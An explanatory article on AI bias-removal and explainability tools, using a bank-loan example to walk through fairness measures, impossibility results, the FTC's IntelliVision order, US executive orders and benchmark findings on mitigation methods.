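# Do bias-removal and explainability tools for AI deliver what they promise?

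## What the tools are and what they are meant to do

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts base decisions partly on software that predicts how a person will behave or what a person needs. Two kings of tools, which can be software or procedures, have been developed for such systems. Bias-removal tools are meant to reduce differences in how an AI system treats groups of people, such as women and men. Explainability tools are meant to show why an AI system gave a particular output. University and company researchers released the best-known examples as free code between 2016 and 2018. Vendors now build such tools into commercial products and cite them when selling AI systems.

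Suppose a bank wants to buy a model for screening loan applications, and the vendor describes it as debiased and explainable. Neither word has a settled technical meaning. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness in the literature. So the bank has to work out for itself what would make the vendor's claim true, starting with how a model picks up bias.

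### How bias enters a model

The vendor begins with records of past applications. Each record holds inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postal district) and a label, the outcome the model should predict. The label might be whether a loan officer approved the application, or whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. This procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect ability to repay from patterns that reflect how officers used to treat people.

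The problem is often in the label. If the label records past approvals, and loan officers held Black applicants to a higher standard, a model that matches the labels well has learned that standard. Repayment seems like a better label, but the bank knows it only for people who received loans. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives a medical example. Models that used past medical costs to predict future need badly underestimated the needs of groups with poor access to care, including African Americans, because these patients had received less care and so had cost less.

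Having too little data about a group causes a different problem. The *Frequently asked questions* page of Fairlearn, a free fairness toolkit, explains that if a company has hired few women and trains a résumé-screening model on its own staff records, the model may be less accurate for women because the records include few of them. A bank with few young or immigrant borrowers faces the same problem. More records will not always help, since an input that predicts well for one group may predict badly for another. The number of years in the current job, for example, is probably a poor guide to whether a seasonal worker will repay a loan.

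Deleting the protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination) fails to remove bias because other, permitted inputs carry information about it. These inputs are called proxies, and a familiar one in the United States is the ZIP code. Suppose the bank holds 1,000 past applications from people with identical finances, 500 from a northern district and 500 from a southern one. Applicants are 80 per cent white in the north and 20 per cent white in the south, and the rest are Black. In both districts, officers approved 70 per cent of the white applicants and 50 per cent of the Black applicants. The vendor now deletes race and trains the model to predict approval.

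Only the district still distinguishes applicants. Officers approved 66 per cent of northerners and 54 per cent of southerners, so those figures become the scores. The average score is then 63.6 for white applicants and 56.4 for Black applicants, so more than a third of the original 20-point gap remains after the deletion. The gap in decisions is much wider. With a cut-off of 60, the bank approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south, and its selection rate (the share of a group that receives the favourable decision) is 80 per cent for white applicants and 20 per cent for Black applicants. Real applicants differ in their finances and real models have many inputs, so the figures show only that the effect is possible. Deletion has a second drawback in every case, because a bank that keeps no record of race will find it hard to measure these gaps.

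Schwartz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias: statistical bias, meaning errors that come from unrepresentative data or the modelling itself; systemic bias, which comes from how institutions work; and human bias in the people who build and use the system. Software acts most directly on statistical bias. In the example, the vendor's fix to the model would not remove the officers who had enforced the unequal standard.

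### Where bias removal acts

A bias-removal tool can change the training data, the training objective or the final decisions. Bellamy and colleagues point out that the choice depends largely on which of these the user can change.

Methods that act on the training data leave the training procedure unchanged. Reweighting gives some past applications more influence than others. Other methods edit the inputs. One in Fairlearn applies a linear transformation that removes any correlation between the inputs and the protected attribute. In the loan example, it would remove the linear relationship between postal district and race, but a flexible model may still pick up subtler relationships between them.

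Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy. Methods that change the training objective add a condition. For example, the vendor might look for the most accurate model whose rate of turning down good borrowers differs between groups by no more than a set amount. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) also describes an adversarial version, which trains two neural networks at once. One learns to predict the outcome, and the other learns to infer the protected attribute from those predictions. Training pushes the first network towards predictions that don't allow the second to infer the attribute.

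The remaining methods keep the model as it is and change how scores become decisions. The bank might use a separate cut-off for each group. Or it might approve members of the disadvantaged group and refuse members of the advantaged one when their scores are near the cut-off, where the model is least certain.

A bank that buys a closed product can use only this last option, because it cannot change the data or the training. To apply separate cut-offs, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, and two people with the same score can then receive different answers because of race. American courts use the term disparate treatment for treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic, and a lender with racial cut-offs would risk that charge. A buyer who is told a product is "debiased" should therefore ask which stage the vendor changed.

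### What an explanation can consist of

The most common kind of explainability tool is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a doctor using a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly to the difference between a baseline score and the score being explained. For a borrower who was refused a loan, SHAP might start from a baseline of 61, add 9 for income, subtract 14 for existing debts and 6 for the postal district, and arrive at 50.

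A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they argued that none of this requires revealing the model's internal logic. A decision usually has several possible counterfactual explanations. The one with the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person are hard or impossible to change.

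Another option is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, which needs no separate explanation. Researchers disagree about whether such models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and readability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that one must be traded for the other, at least for records laid out in meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary American system that predicts re-arrest from more than 130 factors. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well, though no company could easily charge for them. Loan records also have meaningful columns, so a bank can reasonably ask its vendor how much accuracy the complicated model adds.

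Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write accounts of their own decisions. An account may be a justification given after the answer, or stated reasoning, in which the model sets out its steps before or alongside the answer. These accounts need no extra software, and anyone can read them.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the model's output, and convincing if people find it persuasive. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that these qualities should be kept separate, because an explanation can have either without the other and researchers often test for one while claiming both. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and an explanation for it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with any other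 combination of the two qualities.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin points out that criminal history and age both correlate with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions of a re-arrest model fairly well using race alone. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation would conclude that the first had flagged a man because he is Black, when the first might never have received his race as an input. The opposite mistake could happen in lending, where an explanation could cite income when the model had relied on postal district.

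Asking users does not settle whether an explanation is faithful either, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer. A vendor who shows that customers like the explanations, or even perform better with them, has shown something worth knowing, but not that the explanations are faithful.

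Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that an explanation which fails a tenth of the time cannot be trusted. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Their view seems more workable, but the tolerable error depends on the use. A developer looking for faults can tolerate one misleading explanation in ten, but a bank that gives a false reason in every tenth refusal letter has a serious problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would also test models that are considered readable. Researchers long treated attention, the weights that some language systems place on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on it.

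The distinction is urgent for language models because they write so well. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. But in experiments reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior. The explanations therefore contain real information about the models, though even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

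### Who makes the tools, and for whom

IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018 with 71 measures of bias and accuracy and nine bias-removal methods. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* presents it as a way to bring research results to data scientists and developers in industry. In 2020, IBM transferred it and a sister product, AI Explainability 360, to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organization for open-source AI projects. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. LIME and SHAP both came from the University of Washington. Cloud companies offer managed versions of such tools, including Amazon SageMaker Clarify and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, which builds on Fairlearn. A commercial dashboard may therefore run on free code that anyone can inspect. It is worth asking which version it uses, because in June 2026 Fairlearn's latest release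 was days old, while that of AI Fairness 360 dated from April 2024.

The makers of these tools claim less for them than many vendors do. Bellamy and colleagues wanted users to get "from raw data to a fair model as easily as possible", but they also wrote that no single measure is best in all contexts. Weerts and colleagues say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that sometimes the right advice is not to deploy it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation where a model behaves very irregularly around the case in question. According to *OxonFair* (2024), which introduced another toolkit, people can misuse such software as a flawed certificate of fairness.

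Most of the tools serve the people who build models. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, a wider class that includes checklists and documentation templates. Only 82 came with any evidence, even a hypothetical case study, that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. Of those 82, 78.0 per cent addressed developers, 11.0 per cent the end-users of a system and 9.8 per cent the communities it affects, a group that includes loan applicants.

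### From the claim to the outcome

Six conditions must hold for the vendor's claim to mean what the bank hopes, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The aim is right. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are different goals, and someone has to choose. An explanation meant for a developer will rarely suit a refused applicant.

2. The measure is sound. The vendor's figure has to track that aim, on people like the bank's own applicants. Accuracy against biased past approvals fails this condition, and so do user ratings offered as proof of faithfulness.

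3. The model has really changed. The gap should shrink because the system now treats people differently, and not because the vendor picked a flattering measure or test set. For an explainability tool the matching condition is that the explanation is faithful.

4. The improvement survives in use. Applicants change, and so do the bank's policies. In the two-district example a cut-off of 60 produced a gap of 60 percentage points, while a cut-off of 50 would approve everyone and produce none, with the same model and the same people.

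5. People use the tool correctly. An officer may override low scores for some customers more readily than for others, or accept a mistaken refusal because the reason attached to it reads well.

6. The people affected are better off. A bank can close a gap by refusing more of the favoured group, which helps nobody. A loan benefits a borrower who can repay it, and a stated reason benefits a refused applicant who can act on it or contest it.

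## Turning the claim into something that can be checked

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, acted against IntelliVision Technologies, a company that had promised facial recognition with "zero gender or racial bias". The company made this and similar claims on its website from late 2018 to early 2024, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. Its software was used in home security products that let residents in when they show their faces. A false match could admit a stranger, and a missed match could lock out a resident.

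The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support the claim. The company had submitted its algorithms to the standards agency NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the public results were evidence against the claim, because error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. IntelliVision had also credited its lack of bias to training on "millions of faces", when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Even a truly varied training set would have given only a reason to hope that error rates were similar across groups, and the company would still have needed a test to find out.

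IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. The *Decision and Order* runs for 20 years and bars the company from claiming that its facial recognition is accurate or unbiased unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. That means objective tests by qualified people using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record how it ran each test, how many images and different people it used, and anything that contradicts or qualifies the results. Each violation can cost the company up to $51,744.

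The order sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups, and it does not define bias. Ferguson (2024), one of the five commissioners, explained in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* why he could still support it. He wrote that unequal error rates are only one possible meaning of bias. Others concern the developers' intentions, their diligence, or whether a gap reflects a real difference in the world. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to substantiate every meaning that a reasonable customer might take from it, including equal error rates. By the same rule, if the vendor of a "debiased" loan model will not say what the word means, the bank from the previous section can reasonably ask for evidence on every plausible reading.

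### Which bias, which groups, whose data, compared with what

A vendor has to settle four things before anyone can test its claim, including which bias it means. Face recognition software can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two images of the same person. Requiring a closer match reduces the first error but increases the second. A vendor could therefore report a smaller gap between groups in false matches and leave out a larger gap in missed matches.

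The claim must also name the groups it compares. NIST found that many algorithms produced far more false matches for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men. Comparing only men with women would miss most of this. Combinations of groups matter too. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 40 from white men, 60 from white women, 60 from Black men and 40 from Black women. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants each have a 50% approval rate, yet Black women do much worse than Black men.

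The result of a check can depend on the data used. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal rates of the outcome. The usual measures then showed apparent parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent. In such studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race. A bank should want results on people like its own applicants, with labels it has reason to trust.

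Finally, a claim of reduced bias needs a stated baseline. "40 per cent less bias" could mean that a gap fell from 10 percentage points to 6, or from 1 point to 0.6. The baseline might be the vendor's previous model, the bank's current model or the decisions of its loan officers, and a tool can improve on one of these while doing worse than another.

With these answers, the vendor could claim, for example: "Among the bank's borrowers who repaid loans due in 2025, our model's refusal rate at the bank's cut-off would have been at most 2 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. With the current model, the gap would have been 9 points." An auditor with the records could check whether this is true. The claim still covers only people who received loans, but its wording now makes that clear.

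### What the usual measures count

Suppose, unrealistically, that the bank knows which applicants would default. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 would default, and in group B, 20 would. The model flags likely defaulters, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. The model flags 40 of the 50 defaulters in group A and 16 of the 20 in group B. It also flags 10 people in group A and 4 in group B who would have repaid.

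| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved applicants, out of the whole group | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Detection rate | flagged defaulters, out of all defaulters | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False discovery rate | good borrowers, out of everyone flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False positive rate | flagged good borrowers, out of all good borrowers | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

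The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group A, it is 50 divided by 80, or 0.625, which is below the 0.8 that US employment practice treats as a warning sign. Analysts sometimes use the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the whole group. Here it is 10 per cent for one group and 4 per cent for the other. Amsterdam chose this measure for a welfare model.

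The false discovery rate and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both count the same wrongly flagged people. The false discovery rate divides that count by everyone who was flagged, and the false positive rate divides it by everyone who should not have been. Across the 200 decisions, the bank can truthfully say that its refusals are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But a creditworthy applicant cares about the chance of being wrongly refused, and in those same decisions that chance is four times as high in group A.

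### Why the measures conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from arithmetic. Start with the defaulters in a group and multiply by the detection rate to get the correct flags. If 20 per cent of all flags are wrong, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, so divide by four to get the wrong flags. Dividing those by the number of good borrowers gives the false positive rate. Writing p for the base rate, which is the share of the group who are true cases (here, defaulters), the general formula is:

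false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate) × detection rate

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. The groups differ only in the first term, which depends on their base rates and not on the model.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, the American system that predicts re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found support for both statements in the same Florida data, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent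 for white defendants. With those base rates, equal detection and false discovery rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher partly because COMPAS detected a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

The identity takes the base rates as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference in base rates comes from policing, and a gap that seems mathematically unavoidable is partly due to faulty labels.

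A bank that insists on equal false positive rates has to give up something else. It could raise group B's rate to 20 per cent while still detecting 80 per cent of defaulters, but it would wrongly flag 16 people in that group, half of those it refuses there. Or it could lower group A's rate to 5 per cent while keeping the false discovery rate at 20 per cent, but it would detect only 10 of the 50 defaulters.

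### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova's result is that, for yes-or-no decisions, a model with equal false discovery rates across groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal detection rates when base rates differ. A model that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception. It can meet all three conditions even if it misses some defaulters, because its false positive rate is zero in every group. This exception is slightly broader than the one writers often give, which is a perfect model.

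Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Unless the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, no method can meet three conditions at once. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 30 per cent turn out to be true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups.

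Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Let y be the average score of defaulters and x the average score of good borrowers, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. In group A, half the people default, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and x = 1 − y. In group B, 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, so x = (1 − y) / 4. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every defaulter scores 100 per cent and every good borrower scores zero. The proof does not depend on who or what assigns the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so the bank would face the same conflict if it went back to loan officers.

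Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal error rates. If both groups had a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the bank would flag 50 people in group A and 32 in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, a score can have the same distribution in both groups and equal error rates at every cut-off only if it gives no information about the outcome. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair when the groups' data differ, because some further criterion will always fail. Checklists can still be useful, since the theorem counts any difference between the groups as a possible failure, including differences that nobody would consider unjust. But a vendor whose model passes five tests has shown only that it meets those five criteria, not that it is fair in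 general.

### What the results leave possible

The theorems allow a bank to equalise one measure, or even both error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. With a lower cut-off of 0.30 for the second group, both groups have a false positive rate of about 26.9 per cent, and the model misses 26.6 per cent of the second group's true cases. But by Chouldechova's identity, about 46 per cent of the second group's flags are then wrong, compared with about 27 per cent of the first group's.

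They also do not rule out near-equality on all the measures. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and might accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Using mathematical analysis and five real datasets, they found that many models could bring false positive rates, detection rates and false discovery rates close together, even with moderate differences in base rates. If the base rates were 50 and 40 per cent instead of 50 and 20, for example, group A could keep its figures from the table while group B had a detection rate of 82 per cent, a false discovery rate of 22 per cent and a false positive rate of about 15 per cent. Every gap would then be under 5 points.

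Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had already shown that approximate fairness on their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. A tolerance of several points allows larger differences in base rates or more prediction error, though how much depends on the case. With the original base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the bank would need a much better model. If only 5 per cent of flags were wrong in each group and detection stayed at 80 per cent, the false positive rates would be about 4 and 1 per cent.

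*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a general reason why accuracy matters here. For scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, a suitably weighted sum of three gaps between groups equals the model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between score and outcome) multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread across outcomes. The three gaps are the differences in what a score means, in the average score among true cases, and in the average score among everyone else. In the worked example, group A makes up 71 per cent of defaulters and 38 per cent of good borrowers, so the measure of unevenness is about 0.33.

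A bias-removal tool that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one of these measures to another. If a vendor reports that it closed one gap without reducing accuracy, the bank should ask to see the other gaps before and after. The total is a limited test because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out and it excludes selection rates. But a more accurate model has less unfairness to distribute, which undercuts the common assumption that fairness always reduces accuracy.

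A system may also be able to meet different fairness conditions at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reports that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a bank could use calibrated scores and still make decisions with equal error rates.

The bank cannot choose a measure by mathematics alone, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan do not recommend one. The consequences of each error are a better guide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter more. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores direct people towards support, so a high score brings a benefit. A false positive, which harms a defendant at a bail hearing, could then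 give someone help they did not need. For loans, the false positive rate seems the natural starting point from a creditworthy applicant's point of view, although a lender worried about pushing people into debt they cannot repay has reason to look at missed defaulters too.

### Whether removing bias is the right aim

Some critics object even to choosing a measure. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and employment, and that calling software fair is a category error. For example, a vendor may guarantee a maximum racial gap if judges follow its risk thresholds. The guarantee no longer holds if judges follow them only sometimes, or depart from them more often for some defendants.

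Selbst and colleagues also object that formulas leave out much of what people mean by discrimination. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but the outcome is the same as if that person were fired for a lawful reason. Under American law, a large gap in outcomes is only the first step in a case. The employer can then defend its test as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the other side can point to an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. People also still disagree about what fairness requires, so a programmer who builds one answer into software takes a side and makes that answer harder to change.

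*Beyond Debiasing*, by Balayn and Gürses, makes a more political case. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its own position. Balayn and Gürses studied European Union policy documents and found that officials treated cleaner datasets as the main remedy for discrimination by AI. They argue that this turns political problems into design problems, lets the companies that provide AI decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it, and draws attention away from whether the system should exist. They would still have policymakers recommend debiasing techniques for the narrow uses they suit.

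Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination by people is hard to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why he preferred one candidate. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run it again. She can also examine the training data and the outcome that the developers chose to predict, to work out whether a gap between groups came from the inputs, the objective or disadvantages outside the process. In their study of bail decisions in New York, an algorithm's better predictions could in principle have let judges jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime, and Black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most.

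These defenders make their case on the condition that developers keep the data and other components of an algorithm and make them available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. This is a strong argument for systems that outsiders can inspect, but it gives little support to vendors who ask customers to trust a "debiased" label without the records needed to check it. The two camps are closer on human overrides than they look. Selbst and colleagues worry about judges who depart from the score, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues reply that a well-regulated system would record each departure. But testing cannot settle the critics' question of whether a court or a bank should use such a system at all.

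A third group objects to the correction itself. Disparate impact is the American legal term for a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group, such as a diploma requirement that excludes more applicants of one race. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible (Federal Register, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that this liability treats different outcomes as unlawful even without intent to discriminate, and so violates the guarantee of equal treatment by requiring policies that rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The order says businesses must "engage in racial balancing" to avoid ruinous legal costs, as quoted by Crowell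 & Moring in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025).

On this view, a bank treats people fairly when it applies the same rule to everyone, and separate cut-offs for each race are a form of bias. In the two-district example, the model applied one rule and approved white applicants four times as often as Black applicants. Someone who defines fairness as equal treatment could accept that result, at least if the officers' past decisions had been sound, while someone concerned with disparate impact would want the bank to justify using the district. The legal steps that Selbst and colleagues describe weaken the claim that the law demands racial balancing, because a bank or employer with a good enough reason can keep its rule. But banks and employers still have an incentive to adjust the numbers in advance to avoid a lawsuit.

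The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replied in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order is based on a misunderstanding of the law. The group said the order pushes agencies, including the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift earlier settlements. An executive order can change what federal agencies enforce, but it cannot repeal a statute, so a lender or employer cannot treat the order as permission to stop measuring gaps.

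Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies a related idea to government purchases. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which lists the order as enacted, the language models agencies buy must meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. If a vendor adjusts a language model's answers to treat groups more evenly, one customer could call the change bias removal and a federal agency could call it bias. Presidents can revoke such orders and courts can block them, so a buyer who relies on either order should first check that it is still in force.

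## Checking whether bias removal changes a predictive model

Once a vendor has said which gap its tool closes, the bank can check whether the model has really changed and who gained or lost. The checks depend on how the tool works, so this section starts with one method of each type.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting gives every past case a weight. During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as a mistake on a case with a weight of 1. The weight depends only on the person's group and the recorded outcome:

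weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would combine this group with this outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. Suppose a bank has records of 50 men and 50 women, and it approved 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Half the applicants are men and 40 per cent of all applicants were approved, so approved men would make up 20 per cent of the records if sex made no difference. They make up 30 per cent, so each approved man gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67. Approved women make up 10 per cent and get a weight of 2. The 30 approved men now count as 20, and so do the 10 approved women. Refused men get a weight of 1.5 and refused women 0.75, so refusals count as 30 for each sex.

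IBM's toolkit AIF360 offers ready-made reweighting, and Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare model. The bank needs to know the group of each person in the old records, but not the group of new applicants.

Balancing the records with weights doesn't always balance the decisions. In the two-district example, where officers approved 70 per cent of white and 50 per cent of Black applicants, reweighting moves the approval rate for both races to 60 per cent. Since race was the only reason the districts differed, the rate in both districts also moves to 60 per cent, and every applicant gets the same score.

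Now suppose the officers also preferred northerners of either race. They approved 80 per cent of white and 60 per cent of Black applicants in the north, but 60 and 40 per cent in the south. An ordinary model would score northerners at 76 and southerners at 44. Reweighting changes the scores to about 67 and 53, which more than halves the difference between the districts. But with a cut-off of 60, the bank still approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so the selection rates remain 80 per cent for white applicants and 20 per cent for Black applicants.

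### Adding a penalty to the training objective

A fairness penalty adds a second term to the prediction error that ordinary training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses which gap to include, such as the difference in selection rates, and sets λ (lambda), which determines how much extra error is acceptable for a smaller gap. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants and has a gap of 12 percentage points, while another is wrong about 12 per cent and has a gap of 4 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals of error plus λ times the gap are 0.112 and 0.124, so training favours the more accurate model. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 0.16 and 0.14, so training favours the model with the smaller gap. Real training makes many small adjustments instead of choosing between two finished models, but the trade-off is the same.

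A vendor can therefore truthfully say it trained with a fairness penalty even if λ was too small to matter. The bank should ask for results at several values of λ, including zero. Training normally measures the gap on the training records, and the gap among new applicants can differ considerably.

### Setting separate cut-offs, and the legal difficulty

To set a separate cut-off for each group, the developer tries different values on records with known outcomes and calculates the false positive rate and detection rate for each. She then chooses the combination of cut-offs with the fewest errors that keeps the difference between groups in each rate within a set limit.

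If the scores predict better for one group, there may be no cut-off that gives that group exactly the same two rates as the other. The standard solution is to decide some of that group's cases at random. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a 5-point difference makes this unnecessary.

The legal difficulty is that the decision now depends directly on the protected attribute. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigation Methods*, imagine a recruitment model that picks 4 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women for interview, an impact ratio of 0.5. A bias-removal tool changes this to 3 men and 3 women, raising the ratio to 1, but one woman has gained an interview and one man has lost his because of their sex. Waller and colleagues wrote that the United Kingdom prohibited such changes except in special cases of "positive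 action". They considered American law less strict, though racial cut-offs still risk a disparate treatment claim.

They warn that any method with access to the protected attribute carries some of this risk, and that changing the final decisions carries the most. Many organisations avoid collecting the attribute, partly because they misunderstand data protection law, so they cannot use most of these methods. A lender can instead search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same purpose about as well but with smaller gaps between groups.

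### What the early benchmarks found

Researchers usually compared a bias-removal method with the unmodified model. The 2022 survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found this comparison in 254 of 308 experiments. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because a method can shrink the gap between groups by making the model worse.

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a stricter test. It overwrites a random share of the ordinary model's decisions with a single answer and records how far accuracy and the gap in selection rates fall. Suppose the model is 85 per cent accurate with a 20-point gap, and giving everyone that answer would be right 70 per cent of the time. Overwriting half the decisions gives 77.5 per cent accuracy and a 10-point gap. A bias-removal tool that reaches the same gap with 75 per cent accuracy has done worse than random overwriting.

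Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied bias-removal methods. In 15 per cent of cases, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than that from randomly overwriting the model's predictions. In another 34 per cent, the method reduced accuracy and increased bias. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) later used the same test and found that most existing techniques gave a poor trade-off.

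Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 bias-removal methods on eight tasks, counting different settings of the same method separately. The methods included reweighting and Prejudice Remover, which uses a fairness penalty. Fairness improved significantly in 46 per cent of scenarios, predictive performance fell significantly in 53 per cent, and both got worse in 25 per cent. Even the most successful method came first in only 30 per cent of scenarios.

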